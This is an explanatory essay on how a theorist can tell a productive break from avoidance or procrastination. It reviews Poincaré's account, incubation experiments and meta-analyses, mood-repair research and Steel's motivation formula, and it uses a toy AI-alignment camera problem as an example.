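# Telling fruitful incubation from avoidance and procrastination in theoretical research

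## Why time away from a theoretical problem is hard to judge

Incubation is a period away from an unsolved problem after which a person solves it, or makes progress on it, more easily than if they had kept working. Avoidance is turning away from a problem because working on it is unpleasant. Psychologists have mostly studied incubation as part of creativity and problem-solving, and avoidance as part of procrastination. A researcher who sets aside a proof that won't come out has to decide which of the two is happening, and no validated test can settle it. They can draw only on signals of uneven quality and a good deal of advice from people who do this kind of work.

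Much of that advice goes back to the French mathematician Henri Poincaré. In his essay *L'Invention Mathématique*, published in English as "Mathematical Creation" in *The foundations of science*, he described how he found the Fuchsian functions. These keep the same value under a whole group of transformations, somewhat as a sine wave repeats itself along a line. For fifteen days he tried to prove that no such functions could exist, spending an hour or two each day trying a great many combinations and getting nowhere. Then one evening he drank black coffee, could not sleep, and by morning had established that a class of them existed.

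Next he built series to represent the functions, without difficulty. He then left his home in Caen for a geological excursion, and while travelling he forgot about mathematics. At Coutances, as he set his foot on the step of an omnibus, he realized that the transformations he had used to define the functions were identical with those of non-Euclidean geometry. He felt certain, went on with a conversation, and checked the idea only when he got home. Later, "disgusted" with his failure in some arithmetic work, he spent a few days at the seaside. While walking on the bluff, he saw that the transformations of certain quadratic forms were again those of non-Euclidean geometry. Back in Caen he worked out the consequences and systematically attacked the remaining functions, succeeding everywhere except at one point. Military service interrupted him. He thought of the answer to the last difficulty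 in the street, left it alone until his service was over, and then wrote the final memoir in one go.

Poincaré concluded that unconscious work is fruitful only if conscious work comes before and after it. He thought nothing would have happened without the days of seemingly wasted effort beforehand. Checking afterwards matters because ideas that feel certain are sometimes wrong. He had noticed this especially with ideas that came to him in bed, half asleep.

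Poincaré went on the excursion because the School of Mines had organised it, to Mont-Valérien because he owed military service, and to the seaside because he was sick of the problem. He took none of these breaks as a technique for solving problems. He wasn't even stuck before the omnibus idea, since he had just worked out the series without difficulty. Someone judging the trips as he left would probably have mistaken the seaside one for avoidance.

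Poincaré was also recalling events nearly 30 years old, as the psychologist Kenneth Gilhooly (2016) notes in *Incubation and Intuition in Creative Problem Solving*. Poincaré's *Trois suppléments sur les fonctions fuchsiennes*, written for a prize competition, date from 1880. Gilhooly finds the delay curious, because Poincaré was still an active mathematician and could have used more recent examples. He adds that similar famous accounts from Coleridge, Mozart and Kekulé have turned out to be false. Poincaré also had no reason to record the holidays that produced nothing, so his examples may not be representative. The popular picture of incubation rests largely on his memory, but experiments have since provided separate evidence of a modest average benefit from breaks.

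Graham Wallas, an English social psychologist, called this incubation, though Poincaré never did. Wallas's 1926 book, which The Marginalian's *The Art of Thought* (2013) excerpts at length, describes four stages of creative thinking. In preparation, the thinker investigates the problem from every side. In incubation, the thinker stops working on it consciously. Illumination is the arrival of the idea, which no effort of will can bring about. Verification is deliberately testing the idea and giving it an exact form. Wallas allowed that the stages overlap, so someone may be incubating one part of a problem while preparing another.

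Wallas also thought it was often better to work on other problems during incubation than to rest, because that saves time. This makes a break hard to judge, since working on something else is also one of the most common ways to avoid a problem. According to the blog post *Can reading really do harm?* (2022), Wallas feared that the habit of passive reading might be the worst threat to incubation, a worry the blogger does not share. A theoretical article, *Revisiting the Four Stages of Creativity* (2026), treats stepping back as a regulatory decision that thinkers make by monitoring their own thinking, and offers hypotheses for others to test. If it is right, a bad break may start when thinkers misjudge their own state.

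### Incubation, avoidance and the states around them

An impasse is the state in which a solver has run out of moves that seem worth trying. Breaks usually follow an impasse, but people can misjudge whether they have reached one, because they may get frustrated well before they run out of moves. *Mathematics for and by human cognition* (2026) treats frustration as the difference between expected and realised progress, and argues that it can be useful because it gets people off an inefficient path. But that difference depends on the expectation as much as on the path, so someone who expected to prove a lemma within a day will be frustrated if it takes longer, even with plenty left to try.

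Psychologists use "procrastination" more strictly than people do in conversation, to mean voluntarily delaying something one intended to do while expecting to be worse off for the delay. Rist, Engberding and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnostic criteria to differentiate pathological procrastinators from common delayers*, credit this influential definition to the psychologist Piers Steel. They also report a scheme that compares procrastination with sensible, strategic delay. In both, a person voluntarily puts off something important that they meant to do. In procrastination, the delay is also needless and feels bad, and the person goes ahead with it despite the consequences.

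Avoidance is broader than procrastination. A theorist with no deadline and no plan for the week isn't breaking an intention when she stays away from a problem, and she may expect no harm from it. She can still be avoiding the problem because her last three attempts were miserable. Often she will fill the time with displacement activity, which is easier work done in place of the hard problem, such as more reading or tidying a peripheral detail. Drift is time away that has no chosen end and is no longer connected to the problem. It doesn't have to begin with discomfort.

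A reasonable break can turn into avoidance. Suppose a researcher leaves a proof on a Friday, meaning to return to it in a week. When the day comes, the notes look uninviting, a referee report is due, and Monday seems better. Three Mondays later, she has stopped thinking about the proof and winces when a colleague mentions it. *in defence of procrastination*, an essay on academic writing, describes this as guilty non-engagement and contrasts it with waiting in which the writer keeps reading, making notes and talking the ideas through. Reading is therefore a good sign in this account, whereas Wallas apparently saw it as a threat. The essay also concedes that incubation can feel exactly like delay, especially when a deadline is near.

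The change can also go the other way, as it did for Poincaré at the seaside. Shin and Grant (2021) produced something similar on purpose in *When Putting Work Off Pays Off*. They gave people business problems to solve and put varying numbers of funny YouTube videos within easy reach. People in the conditions that tempted them to delay moderately came up with more creative ideas than those in the low- or high-delay conditions. Part of the effect came from reframing, which means representing the problem in a way that changes which moves are available. In a field study at a Korean furniture company, supervisors also rated moderate procrastinators as the most creative, provided that the employees found the work interesting or the job required new ideas. Procrastination was still associated with lower efficiency.

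This shows that an unplanned break can help, but the finding applies only loosely to theory because a proof, unlike a business proposal, can't be creative without being correct. Shin and Grant also define procrastination more loosely than Steel does. They require only that the person know the delay might be harmful, so some of what they measured may have been ordinary delay.

In *What's the Difference Between Incubation and Procrastination?* (Wishful Thinking, 2007), the poet and coach Mark McGuinness says that procrastination happens before hard work and incubation happens after it. This rule works well for someone who hasn't started. It is much less useful for a theorist eight months into a problem, because she has already done hard work whether she is incubating the problem or avoiding it.

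### Why theory gives so little to go on

An experimenter who wonders whether a line of work is still promising can usually run an experiment. The result comes from outside her own thinking and leaves a record. Theorists get less of this kind of feedback. In *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective*, alignment researcher Mark Xu argues that theory follows much the same loop as experiment, with hypotheses and attempts to falsify them, but that the tests are thought experiments, toy examples and computations. He thinks this gives enough feedback for steady progress, though he grants that good feedback is harder to get. A break is hard to judge because the theorist has to supply most of the tests herself. If she is tired or has come to dread the problem, her tests are likely to get worse along with her ideas.

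AI alignment theory, Xu's field, shows the difficulty. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what their designers intend, including systems that may know more than the people overseeing them. Theorists in the field work with definitions, candidate algorithms and counterexamples, often for systems that nobody has built yet. One of their problems is eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means getting an AI to report what it knows, even where people cannot check the answer directly. In Xu's toy version, two cameras, x and y, watch a diamond. Each camera shows a diamond if the diamond is really there (d) or if someone has hacked that camera (hx or hy), so x = d OR hx, and y = d OR hy. A good reporting method would answer the question "is the diamond there?" with d, while a bad one would answer with "x AND y", which is also true when the diamond is gone and someone has hacked both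 cameras.

Suppose a single hack, h, controls both cameras. Then x = d OR h and y = d OR h. The diamond, d, and the hack are interchangeable in this model, so no method that uses only the model can distinguish them. Xu asks what structure the simplified model is missing, a sensible question that might take an afternoon or a few months to answer. Someone stuck on it could spend a productive week ruling out six candidate structures in her head and have nothing written down, just as if she had avoided the question all week.

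Xu's remedy is to insist on units of progress every few days or weeks. These are concrete products that another person can inspect, such as an example, a counterexample, an algorithm or a lemma. One reader of his essay objected that Darwin spent about a year and a half looking for the reason why species change. A few months in, Darwin saw that breeders produce change by selection. He then stayed confused for roughly another year, by this reader's account without obvious concrete progress, before he saw that selection could also happen in nature. This is a fair objection to a weekly quota, but it has the same weakness as evidence as Poincaré's story, because people remember the long periods without visible progress that ended in a theory.

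### Two ways of getting it wrong

One error is to force work on a problem that should have been set aside for a while. The researcher may spend hours in fixation, held to an unhelpful approach because it came to mind first. A less obvious harm is that the forced work can hide a flaw. *in defence of procrastination* argues that a section may feel impossible to write because the argument has a hole in it, and that a writer who pushes on regardless can end up with complete paragraphs that gloss over the hole. The essay calls this avoidance too, which seems right. The equivalent in theoretical work would be a page of correct manipulations that avoids the step nobody can justify.

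The opposite error is to excuse avoidance as rest. Avoidance wastes time, and the late start leaves only the most familiar approach within reach. The time away may not be restful either. Rist and colleagues report from clinical experience that chronic procrastinators often cannot switch off from the task they are putting off and get little enjoyment from what they do instead. A break can also come too soon. Software developers interviewed for *Theory of Developer Momentum* (2026) recommended that anyone who is stuck and starting to panic take in everything learned so far, go home and sleep on it. But one of them warned that a premature break can be counterproductive, however uncomfortable it is to sit there not knowing what to try.

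A researcher who forces the work tends to stop eventually, because she gets exhausted or somebody reads the page and finds the gap. Nothing similar ends avoidance, particularly when there is no deadline. Either way, she doesn't find out what would have happened if she had made the other choice. She takes each break only once, on one problem, so even a long career may teach her less about her breaks than she supposes.

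Questionnaires from procrastination research do not show whether a particular break from a problem is incubation or procrastination. In *Past Negative Consequences of Unnecessary Delay as a Marker of Procrastination*, Svartdal and Nemtcan (2022) reviewed more than 175 items in 18 scales and found only two that addressed any expectation of being worse off, although the standard definition of procrastination requires that expectation. The scales therefore risk failing to separate harmful delay from other kinds. Svartdal and Nemtcan propose asking about past harm from needless delay, which may well work better, but it measures a person's history rather than the current break.

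Rist and colleagues built diagnostic criteria for pathological procrastination from the answers of 990 German students. A diagnosis requires needless delay of important tasks and strong interference with personal goals, plus at least two of four further features, such as time pressure or performance below one's potential. The criteria identified 92% of the students whom a separate statistical analysis had grouped as pathological procrastinators. But each feature must have been present for at least half a year, so nobody could use the criteria to decide whether a researcher should return to a lemma after a few days away.

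## What a break does for a stuck problem

In the standard psychology experiment on incubation, one group works on a problem for a few minutes, does something unrelated for a few more, and then goes back to the problem. A control group spends the same total time working on the problem, but without a break. If the interrupted group does better, the break probably helped.

Gilhooly, Georgiou and colleagues (2012), in *Don't Wait to Incubate*, ran a typical incubation experiment with 184 students, who had to think of unusual uses for a brick. Some worked for five minutes, spent four minutes on either anagrams or mental rotation puzzles, and then returned to the brick for two more minutes. Control students worked on the brick for seven minutes straight. Others heard the instructions about the brick, switched at once to anagrams or rotations for four minutes, and then started on the brick. Students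 who took a break produced more uses than the controls, and more that were new to them, and those who took it before doing any work did best. Among the students who stopped partway, the gain appeared only in the last two minutes, as expected if the break caused it.

Thinking of uses for a brick is a divergent task, meaning it has many acceptable answers. Psychologists also use insight problems, which have one answer that people usually reach by seeing the problem differently. One example comes from *The Eyes as a Mirror of the Unconscious* (Macchi, Turco and colleagues, 2026). One box holds two white balls, one holds two black balls, and one holds a ball of each colour. Each box had a correct label, but someone has moved the labels so that they are all wrong. What is the smallest number of balls you must draw to find out what is in every box?

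Drawing one ball is enough, if it comes from the box labelled "black and white". That label is wrong, so if the ball is white, the other ball in the box must be white too. The box labelled "two black" must then hold the mixed pair, and the last box holds the two black balls. In an earlier study, only 15% of people solved the puzzle in its usual wording, which draws attention to the balls. When the researcher reworded it to put the labels first, 60% did. The facts were the same in both versions, so the difficulty must have come largely from fixation on the balls. To have the same effect, a break would have to help people shift their attention to the labels on their own.

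### Five explanations

Suppose a theorist is working on the two-camera problem, where a single hack can fool both cameras. She adds a third camera and then a fourth, but the same hack fools those too. She leaves the problem alone for a day and comes back with a better idea. Psychologists have at least five explanations for what happened.

A researcher who takes a break from a problem may keep working on it for a few minutes at a time, perhaps on the bus and again while cooking, and may not even remember doing so. Psychologists call this intermittent conscious work. If it explains the whole benefit of a break, there is nothing special about incubation. *Hatching a Theory of Incubation Effects* (Kaplan and Davidson, 1989) quotes a scientist, J. E. Teeple, who used to get ideas while reading detective stories on the train. He once checked the time and realised that he had been looking at the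 same page for about three-quarters of an hour.

Another possibility is that the break helps her forget. Each time she tries another camera, that approach comes to mind more easily and crowds out the alternatives. During the break it fades, so other ideas have a better chance when she returns. She also forgets the details of her failed attempts but keeps the general facts she learned from them, such as that a shared hack defeats any number of cameras.

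The psychologist Eliaz Segal proposed a simpler explanation. According to a blog summary of his paper, *Incubation in Problem Solving* (2014), he thought a break releases people from a false organizing assumption. The theorist might have assumed, for instance, that the answer had to lie in the sensors. On his account, she only needs to take her attention off the problem long enough to start again from somewhere else, and she doesn't need to forget anything or work on it unconsciously.

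The unconscious-work account holds that a researcher's mind keeps processing the problem while she attends to other things. Gilhooly suggests that activation spreads from the ideas she has been using to associated ones, while the goal stays active just below awareness. When a promising combination turns up, it and the goal would strengthen each other until both became conscious. Wallas thought that people could sometimes feel this coming, and advised them to drop any distraction when they did.

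Gilhooly doesn't think that unconscious work could carry out a chain of reasoning. Multiplying 364 by 279, for example, means holding intermediate results in mind, and he argues that people can do that only consciously. Poincaré likewise said that unconscious work never produces the result of a long calculation. If they are right, a theorist might get the idea for a proof this way, but she would still have to construct the proof consciously.

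Finally, she may have come across a useful cue while she was away, which psychologists call opportunistic assimilation. She sat through a talk about medical tests that all fail for the same reason, and it reminded her of the cameras. People don't always notice such cues. Kaplan and Davidson describe a 1964 experiment in which people looked for a word that went with three others, such as "party" for "surprise", "line" and "birthday". Between attempts, they solved analogies whose answers included some of the words they had missed. They then did better on those items, but none reported noticing the connection. An idea from an unnoticed cue would feel to the solver just like one from unconscious work.

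These explanations lead to different predictions about a break. Researchers have derived some of the predictions below, and the others follow from the explanations.

| Explanation | How long the break should be | What to do in it | What the solver would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermittent conscious work | Longer, for more chances to think | Something easy that leaves room for the problem | Thoughts about the problem, which she may later forget |
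| Forgetting | Long enough for the failed approach to fade | Similar work, which interferes with the old approach, or a change of place | Little during the break; afterwards the old approach comes to mind less readily |
| Fresh look | Length makes no difference | Anything that takes her attention | Little during the break; a different starting point on her return |
| Unconscious work | Longer, for more processing | Something undemanding and unlike the problem | An idea that arrives unprompted, or very soon after she returns |
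| Chance cues | Longer, for more encounters | Varied activity, some of it near the subject | An idea with a trigger, which she may miss |

Several of these could happen in the same break. The last column is of little help to a researcher who wants to know whether her own break is working, because under two of the five explanations she would notice almost nothing until she returns to the problem.

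### Testing the explanations

Segal tested his idea by having people work on a geometry problem until they felt stuck. They had to find the combined area of a square and a parallelogram lying across it, which becomes easy once the solver sees the two shapes as a pair of right-angled triangles that slide together into a rectangle. Some people then took a break of 4 or 12 minutes, during which they either did a demanding crossword or browsed newspapers. After the break, they worked on the problem for up to 6 more minutes.

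The people who took a break did better than those who didn't. Neither the length of the break nor how demanding the activity was made a difference, as the fresh-look account predicts. This is useful evidence because Segal waited until people were stuck, whereas most experimenters stop everyone at a fixed time, stuck or not. But he used a single spatial puzzle, and both of his breaks were short, so the result doesn't show that an afternoon away is as good as a fortnight.

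Gilhooly and colleagues checked whether students in their brick experiment had been consciously thinking about the brick during the break. If so, their performance on the anagrams and rotations should have suffered, but the researchers found no sign of impairment compared with control students who did the same anagrams and rotations as separate tasks. They also reasoned that the students who neglected the filler task most should have gained most on the brick, making the two scores negatively correlated. Only two of the eight correlations were negative, and the only statistically significant one was positive.

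Surprisingly, researchers had hardly ever made this check before. Gilhooly concludes from it, and from similar results elsewhere, that intermittent conscious work can safely be ruled out, which goes a little too far. The groups that took breaks had only 22 to 30 students each, so the experiment could easily have missed a small impairment, and a useful thought about a brick might take only two seconds. The check does make such work unlikely as the main explanation in the laboratory, but not for a theorist's week away, when she will almost certainly think about the problem at some point.

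### Unconscious work or forgetting?

Gilhooly's main argument for unconscious work is based on the students who took their break before trying anything. They had no failed approach to forget or false assumption to drop, but they did better than the students who took their break partway through. Hidden conscious work also seems to be ruled out, so Gilhooly considers unconscious work the best remaining explanation.

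He also has evidence from filler tasks. If unconscious work draws on the same mental resources as conscious work, a verbal filler should interfere with a verbal problem more than a spatial filler does. If breaks work through forgetting, the verbal filler should help more, because it interferes with the old approach. In a 2013 experiment, Gilhooly's group found that people did better when the filler differed from the problem, as unconscious work predicts. The brick experiment, however, had found no difference between anagrams and rotations, which fits neither theory. Gilhooly and colleagues offer a plausible explanation, though they thought of it after seeing the result. They suggest that finding uses for a brick may need imagery as well as words, so both fillers interfered equally.

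The evidence on breaks taken before any work is also mixed for tasks other than listing ideas. Several teams failed to reproduce the benefit for decision-making. A meta-analysis of 92 decision studies, which Gilhooly cites, did find a small average benefit, but it was larger when the break was shorter. If the mind works on the problem during the break, we would expect longer breaks to help more.

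Steven Smith, a psychologist at Texas A&M University, has argued since the 1980s that breaks help because people forget what was blocking them. In one of his experiments, people tried word problems that came with either helpful or misleading cues. Those who failed took breaks of different lengths, then tried to recall the cues and solve the problems. People given misleading cues were more likely to find the solution if they had forgotten the cue, and more likely to have forgotten it after a longer break. Unlike Segal's result, this gives some reason to think that the length of a break matters, at least when something specific is blocking the solution.

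*The Past and Future of Research on So-Called Incubation Effects* (2024) objects to the word "incubation" because it wrongly implies unconscious work. On the chapter's account, a dominant response blocks a more creative one until the solver forgets the dominant one, which can happen through delay, inhibition of the memory, or a change of surroundings. In support of forgetting as the explanation, the chapter adds that laboratories did not produce incubation effects reliably until the late twentieth century, when researchers began to study what causes and relieves fixation.

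Macchi and colleagues tried to observe unconscious work more directly. Pupils widen with mental effort, so they measured the pupils of 40 students during a break from the three-box puzzle. The students worked on the puzzle for four minutes, and none of them solved it. They then did simple sums for eight minutes before being given the puzzle again without warning. Eleven solved it. During the sums, the pupils of those eleven had stayed roughly the same size. The pupils of the other 29 had gradually shrunk, as did those of 42 control students who did only the sums.

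Macchi and colleagues interpret the steady pupils as a sign of unconscious effort. But the difference was barely statistically significant (p = .048), and it depends on eleven people. It is also a difference between people who solved the puzzle and people who didn't, and these groups may have differed from the start. Some solvers may have kept thinking about the boxes consciously. The solvers did about as many sums as everyone else, but this is only weak evidence against conscious thinking, because the sums were so easy.

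Gilhooly and Smith disagree less about a person who is already stuck than about incubation in general. Gilhooly accepts that a break after a period of work could involve both forgetting and unconscious work. A theorist with four failed cameras has plenty to forget, and Smith's experiment links forgetting to solving fairly directly. Forgetting therefore seems the more likely way a break would help her, though unconscious work may also help. Gilhooly's strongest evidence applies more to reading a problem some time before starting on it.

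### How much a break helps

*Does incubation enhance problem solving?* (2009), by Ut Na Sio and Thomas Ormerod, was the first large meta-analysis of incubation. Across 117 studies, people who took a break scored on average 0.29 standard deviations higher than people who didn't (an effect size, or d, of 0.29). In *Exploration of impact of incubation on creativity* (2024), Liu, Li and colleagues used 195 effects from 52 studies and found a somewhat larger d of 0.393, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.253 to 0.533.

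Effect sizes are easier to judge as probabilities. Suppose scores follow a bell curve with the same spread among people who took a break and people who didn't. If breaks did nothing, a randomly chosen person who took a break would do better than a randomly chosen person who didn't 50% of the time. The probability is about 58% using Sio and Ormerod's figure and about 61% using Liu and colleagues' figure. Liu and colleagues' interval runs from about 57% to 65%, so the two estimates agree quite well.

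This benefit is real, but a researcher could not detect it by tracking her own breaks. If she took a dozen a year, she could not tell 58% from 50%. The figures compare groups of people, some of whom may have done worse because they took a break, so they don't mean that 58% of breaks help.

Sio and Ormerod found larger benefits from breaks for divergent tasks than for insight problems. Gilhooly and colleagues put their average for divergent tasks at 0.65, roughly double the overall average. This is somewhat discouraging for anyone stuck on a proof, which has to reach one particular conclusion. A theorist who needs a list of possible counterexamples, or a new definition to try, has something more like a divergent task and may gain more from a break.

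People also benefited more from a break when they had worked on the problem for longer beforehand. This agrees with Poincaré's view that the hard days at the desk were necessary, but it seems to conflict with Gilhooly's finding that a break works best before any work at all. The results may differ because the brick task needs very little preparation, since everyone already knows what a brick is like.

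The two meta-analyses disagree about what to do during a break. Sio and Ormerod found that demanding activities reduced the benefit, and that for verbal insight problems an easy activity was better than rest. Liu and colleagues found no difference by cognitive load. Their focus on creative tasks may explain some of the disagreement, and finding no difference doesn't prove that none exists. But Segal's results with the crossword and newspapers also suggest that load makes no difference. The usual advice to do something light may still be sensible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looked in 2009.

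Liu and colleagues found that the effect varied with the type of cue, with misleading cues differing from helpful or irrelevant ones. They interpret this as evidence that breaks help people out of rigid thinking, which would support Smith. But their abstract also calls the effect with misleading cues "stronger and more negative", which is hard to reconcile with that reading, so it would be unwise to rely much on this result. *Examining tasks and contexts that facilitate the experience of incubation while problem-solving* (Both, Needham and Wood, 2004) reports experiments in which the benefit of a break depended on what hint people received and when. Cues clearly influence the effect of a break, but nobody has a simple rule for how.

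The averages also come from a literature in which several results failed to replicate in other laboratories. Kaplan and Davidson identified 17 early studies, 11 of which found a benefit over continuous work in at least some conditions. In a 1969 study, people had to divide an L-shaped farm into four identical parts, and those who took a break with helpful pictures in view did far better than those who worked straight through. Two later researchers repeated the study and found no benefit. More than half of their control group solved the problem, compared with 10% of the original one, so an unusually weak control group may have produced the first result. Kaplan and Davidson also suspected that studies with null results had often gone unpublished, which would make any average of published studies likely to be too high.

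### Mind wandering

Some of the best-known evidence that doing an easy task during a break helps comes from a 2012 experiment by Baird and colleagues, which had more than 900 citations by April 2021. People listed unusual uses for everyday objects. One group then did a demanding memory task, another did an easier version, a third rested, and a fourth carried on without a break. The group with the easier task reported more mind wandering than the group with the demanding one, and afterwards came up with more creative uses than any other group. Baird and colleagues concluded that the mind wandering had helped.

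Murray, Liang and colleagues, in *What are the benefits of mind wandering to creativity?*, tested this conclusion in two studies with 443 participants and found no evidence for it. In the first, people watched digits appear on a screen for 15 minutes. When a red digit appeared, those with the easy task said whether it was odd or even, while those with the demanding task said whether the digit two steps earlier was odd or even. About once a minute, they were asked what they had just been thinking about, which is probably more reliable than Baird's method of asking a single question at the end of the break. Everyone then had two and a half minutes to think of uses for a brick.

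The study was a conceptual replication, meaning that it tested the same idea with a different procedure. In Murray's first study the break came before any work on the brick, whereas Baird's participants had already started. This difference may matter, because if mind wandering helps people escape from ideas they are stuck on, Murray's participants had no such ideas yet. However, two other teams kept the break in the middle and also found no relation between mind wandering and later performance. A 2017 study did find that people whose minds wandered more solved more word puzzles of the "party" type, but this is only a correlation, and it concerns a different sort of problem.

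Murray and colleagues doubt that unrelated thought causes creativity at all. The evidence doesn't settle whether they're right, but it does mean that a theorist can't take an afternoon of daydreaming as a sign that incubation is under way.

### How long, and after how much work?

Few experimenters have varied both the timing and the length of a break. Silveira did so in a 1971 thesis that Kaplan and Davidson describe in detail. In her puzzle, a man has four chains of three links each and wants to join them into one closed loop for 15 cents. Opening a link costs 2 cents and closing one costs 3. The solution is to open all three links of one chain and use them to join the other three chains.

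Silveira interrupted people after 3 or 13 minutes of work, for half an hour or three and a half hours. Only those who had worked for 13 minutes and then taken the long break did better than people who worked straight through. She repeated that result in a second experiment, but another researcher later failed to reproduce it. A longer break isn't always better. In two studies on listing the consequences of imaginary events, people did better after 20 minutes away than after 10, but better after 30 than after 60.

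Kaplan and Davidson noticed that a break seemed to help on its own when it lasted 6 to 16 times as long as the work before it. Shorter breaks tended to help only when combined with something else, such as a hint. Kaplan and Davidson offered this pattern, which comes from only a handful of studies, as something to investigate. The ratio certainly can't scale up to research, because a theorist who had spent a month on a lemma would have to stay away for at least six months.

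A break can also do harm if it comes at a bad moment. In a 1969 study, people who scored high on a test of problem-solving ability did better without an interruption, while low scorers benefited from one. The researchers thought that the break had disrupted an orderly search in the high scorers and a misguided one in the low scorers. Kaplan and Davidson reasonably conclude that a break's effect depends on whether the person is at a dead end or on a productive path. A break could therefore help a theorist with one problem and hinder the same theorist on another.

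### From minutes to weeks

Most of the tasks in Kaplan and Davidson's review took less than an hour. They defend such short experiments by arguing that the mechanisms behind incubation probably operate within that time. This defense is fair, though limited. If a misleading idea can fade in 12 minutes, it can presumably also fade over a weekend.

But over a weekend or a month, a theorist can also recover from exhaustion, or read a paper or learn a technique that lets her do something she couldn't do before, which is hardly possible in 12 minutes. Kaplan and Davidson also mention regression to the mean, the tendency for an unusually bad performance to be followed by a more normal one. People are likely to abandon a problem on a bad day, so the next attempt will often go better whatever they do in between. Experimenters can control for this by comparing groups, but a researcher on her own may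 credit a break with an improvement that a night's sleep or an ordinary day would have brought.

She may also forget too much. The forgetting that frees her from the fifth camera can also erase her reasons for rejecting the first four, and she may have to work through them again. Such forgetting matters a good deal with a definition that took three weeks to understand, but little with a brick, because everything the solver needs there is common knowledge.

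Gilhooly says his account applies best to small problems, such as finding uses for objects, and that larger real-life problems need further work. Some researchers have gone outside the laboratory, notably with a diary study of physicists and writers, and others have let people choose their own breaks. But nearly all the evidence that breaks cause better solutions comes from short tasks in which an experimenter imposed the breaks.

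The experimenter also decides when the break ends, and returns the problem to the participants after 4 minutes, or three and a half hours. They haven't spent months failing at it and have little reason to dread it. The averages of 0.29 and 0.393 therefore describe breaks from which people came back on time. They don't measure how often a theorist who puts down a painful problem will pick it up again.

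## How avoidance works and why it can look like research

A theorist who has put a proof aside has no experimenter to bring her back to it, and when she thinks of returning, she is likely to remember how badly the last attempt went. Thinking about the proof is unpleasant, so she turns to something else and feels better. The relief reinforces turning away, which makes her a little more likely to do it again.

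In *Procrastination and the Priority of Short-Term Mood Regulation*, Sirois and Pychyl (2013) argue that people choose delays they expect to regret because they want to feel better now, and they leave their future selves to deal with the consequences. Sirois and Pychyl call this short-term mood repair. In their example, someone with a report due the next day decides to catch up on email, hoping to feel more in the mood for the report afterwards.

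In a 2001 experiment that Sirois and Pychyl describe, people whom the researchers had put in a bad mood spent more time procrastinating and less time preparing for the next task. The bad mood didn't have to come from the task itself, so a theorist might avoid a lemma partly because a journal has just rejected her last paper.

People are most likely to put off tasks that they find boring or frustrating, or that lack meaning or structure. A proof that a researcher is stuck on is frustrating and has no obvious next step, even if it isn't boring.

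The relief doesn't last. Sirois and Pychyl cite earlier work in which procrastinators ended up feeling worse overall than if they had worked all along. People also feel guilt and shame about the delay itself, and remembering past delays makes them more anxious. Someone who has missed a chance to act may avoid a similar chance because taking it would remind her of the first. This would explain why a researcher who meant to return to a proof on Friday can find the same proof harder to face a few weeks later.

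A theorist may also comfort herself in a way that makes her less likely to start. In one study, procrastinators who read about stressful situations preferred thoughts like "at least it wasn't worse" to thoughts like "if only I had started sooner". Thinking "at least I didn't waste the month on a false lemma" would cheer her up, but it wouldn't give her a reason to open her notes.

Most of the other evidence is correlational. *Procrastination and Stress* describes a nine-month study of more than 3,500 Swedish university students. Those who procrastinated more at the start reported more stress at the end, even after the researchers adjusted for initial stress. Mood repair predicts that order of events, though something else about the students could have caused both.

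### Dread or indifference?

Newer studies partly support this account. *Psychology researchers identify a key emotional pattern among procrastinators* (Dolan, 2026) describes research in which frequent procrastinators set meaningful goals and imagined achieving them as vividly as anyone else. They were more anxious about failing, particularly at short-term goals. The anxiety is what Sirois and Pychyl would expect, but the vivid imagining fits less well with their suggestion that procrastinators have trouble connecting with their future selves.

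If people procrastinate to escape a bad feeling, reducing the feeling should help. Garg, Shelat and Schooler (2025), in *Now I feel like I’m going to get to it soon*, tried to do this in a study of 1,035 people, each of whom named a task they were putting off. About a third then answered a few short questions: why they were avoiding the task, what they would gain by finishing it, what an easy part of it would be, how long that part would take, and what small reward they would give themselves for doing it. The rest answered neutral questions or only named the task.

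Afterwards, the people who had answered all the questions said they were somewhat more likely to do the task within a day (an average of 5.38 on a scale from 0 to 9, compared with 4.88 for the others, d of about 0.2). They also rated the benefits of finishing as slightly more desirable, but they were no less averse to the task. The exercise may have been too weak to change that, since it never explicitly asked people to name their feelings. Garg and colleagues also measured only what people said they would do, and procrastinators usually do intend to finish their tasks.

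Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Modulating task-outcome value to mitigate real-world procrastination via noninvasive brain stimulation*, measured whether 46 chronic procrastinators put off real tasks. Over seven sessions, half of them received a weak electric current through the scalp, over a part of the brain involved in self-control and in valuing future rewards, and the other half received a sham treatment. Before the sessions, 16 of the 23 people in each group put off the task they had named for the following day. After the last session, 13 people in the sham group still did, but nobody in the treated group did.

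The treated group had come to find their tasks less unpleasant and the results more worth having, but only the second change statistically accounted for the drop in procrastination. The trial was small, its result was surprisingly clean, and participants reported on their own tasks, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on it. It also doesn't refute the mood-repair explanation, because this kind of analysis can't show what would have happened if only the unpleasantness had changed.

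Still, both studies suggest that people may put off a task because they dread it or because finishing it no longer seems worth much, and often for both reasons. A theorist who no longer believes her theorem matters could behave exactly like one who is afraid of it, but feeling calmer about the proof would help only the one who is afraid.

### A formula for putting things off

Piers Steel, whose definition of procrastination most researchers use, has a theory that gives the value of the outcome a central place. *Problematic smartphone use and academic procrastination over an academic year* summarises his earlier meta-analysis, in which people procrastinated more when they doubted that they could do the task, found it unpleasant or were impulsive. His temporal motivation theory combines similar ingredients in a formula:

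motivation = (expectancy × value) ÷ (1 + impulsiveness × delay)

Expectancy is how likely the person thinks she is to succeed, and value is how rewarding she would find success. Delay is how long she would have to wait for the reward. Impulsiveness is how steeply she discounts distant rewards.

Suppose a theorist with an impulsiveness of 0.1 has three things she could do on Monday morning. The numbers are invented, and the delays are in days.

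| Task | Expectancy | Value | Delay | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prove the stuck theorem | 0.1 | 100 | 100 | 0.9 |
| Answer an email | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Prove a small lemma | 0.6 | 10 | 2 | 5 |

The theorem is worth fifty times as much as the email, but she is less than half as motivated to work on it, mostly because its reward is delayed. If she didn't discount delayed rewards, the theorem would score 10, the lemma 6 and the email 2, and she would start with the theorem. With these numbers, she would prefer the theorem to the email only if her impulsiveness were below 0.04, and to the lemma only if it were below about 0.007. So she doesn't need to be unusually impulsive to spend the morning on something else.

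Each failed attempt may make this worse by lowering her expectancy. If it falls from 0.1 to 0.05, the theorem's score halves while the email's stays the same.

Most procrastinators eventually start because a deadline gets closer. Suppose the theorem were an essay with the same expectancy and value. It would score 5 ten days before the deadline, the same as the lemma, and about 9 one day before. But a theorem doesn't get closer to being proved just because time passes. After three weeks of avoiding it, the theorist is still about 100 days from a proof, and her motivation is still 0.9.

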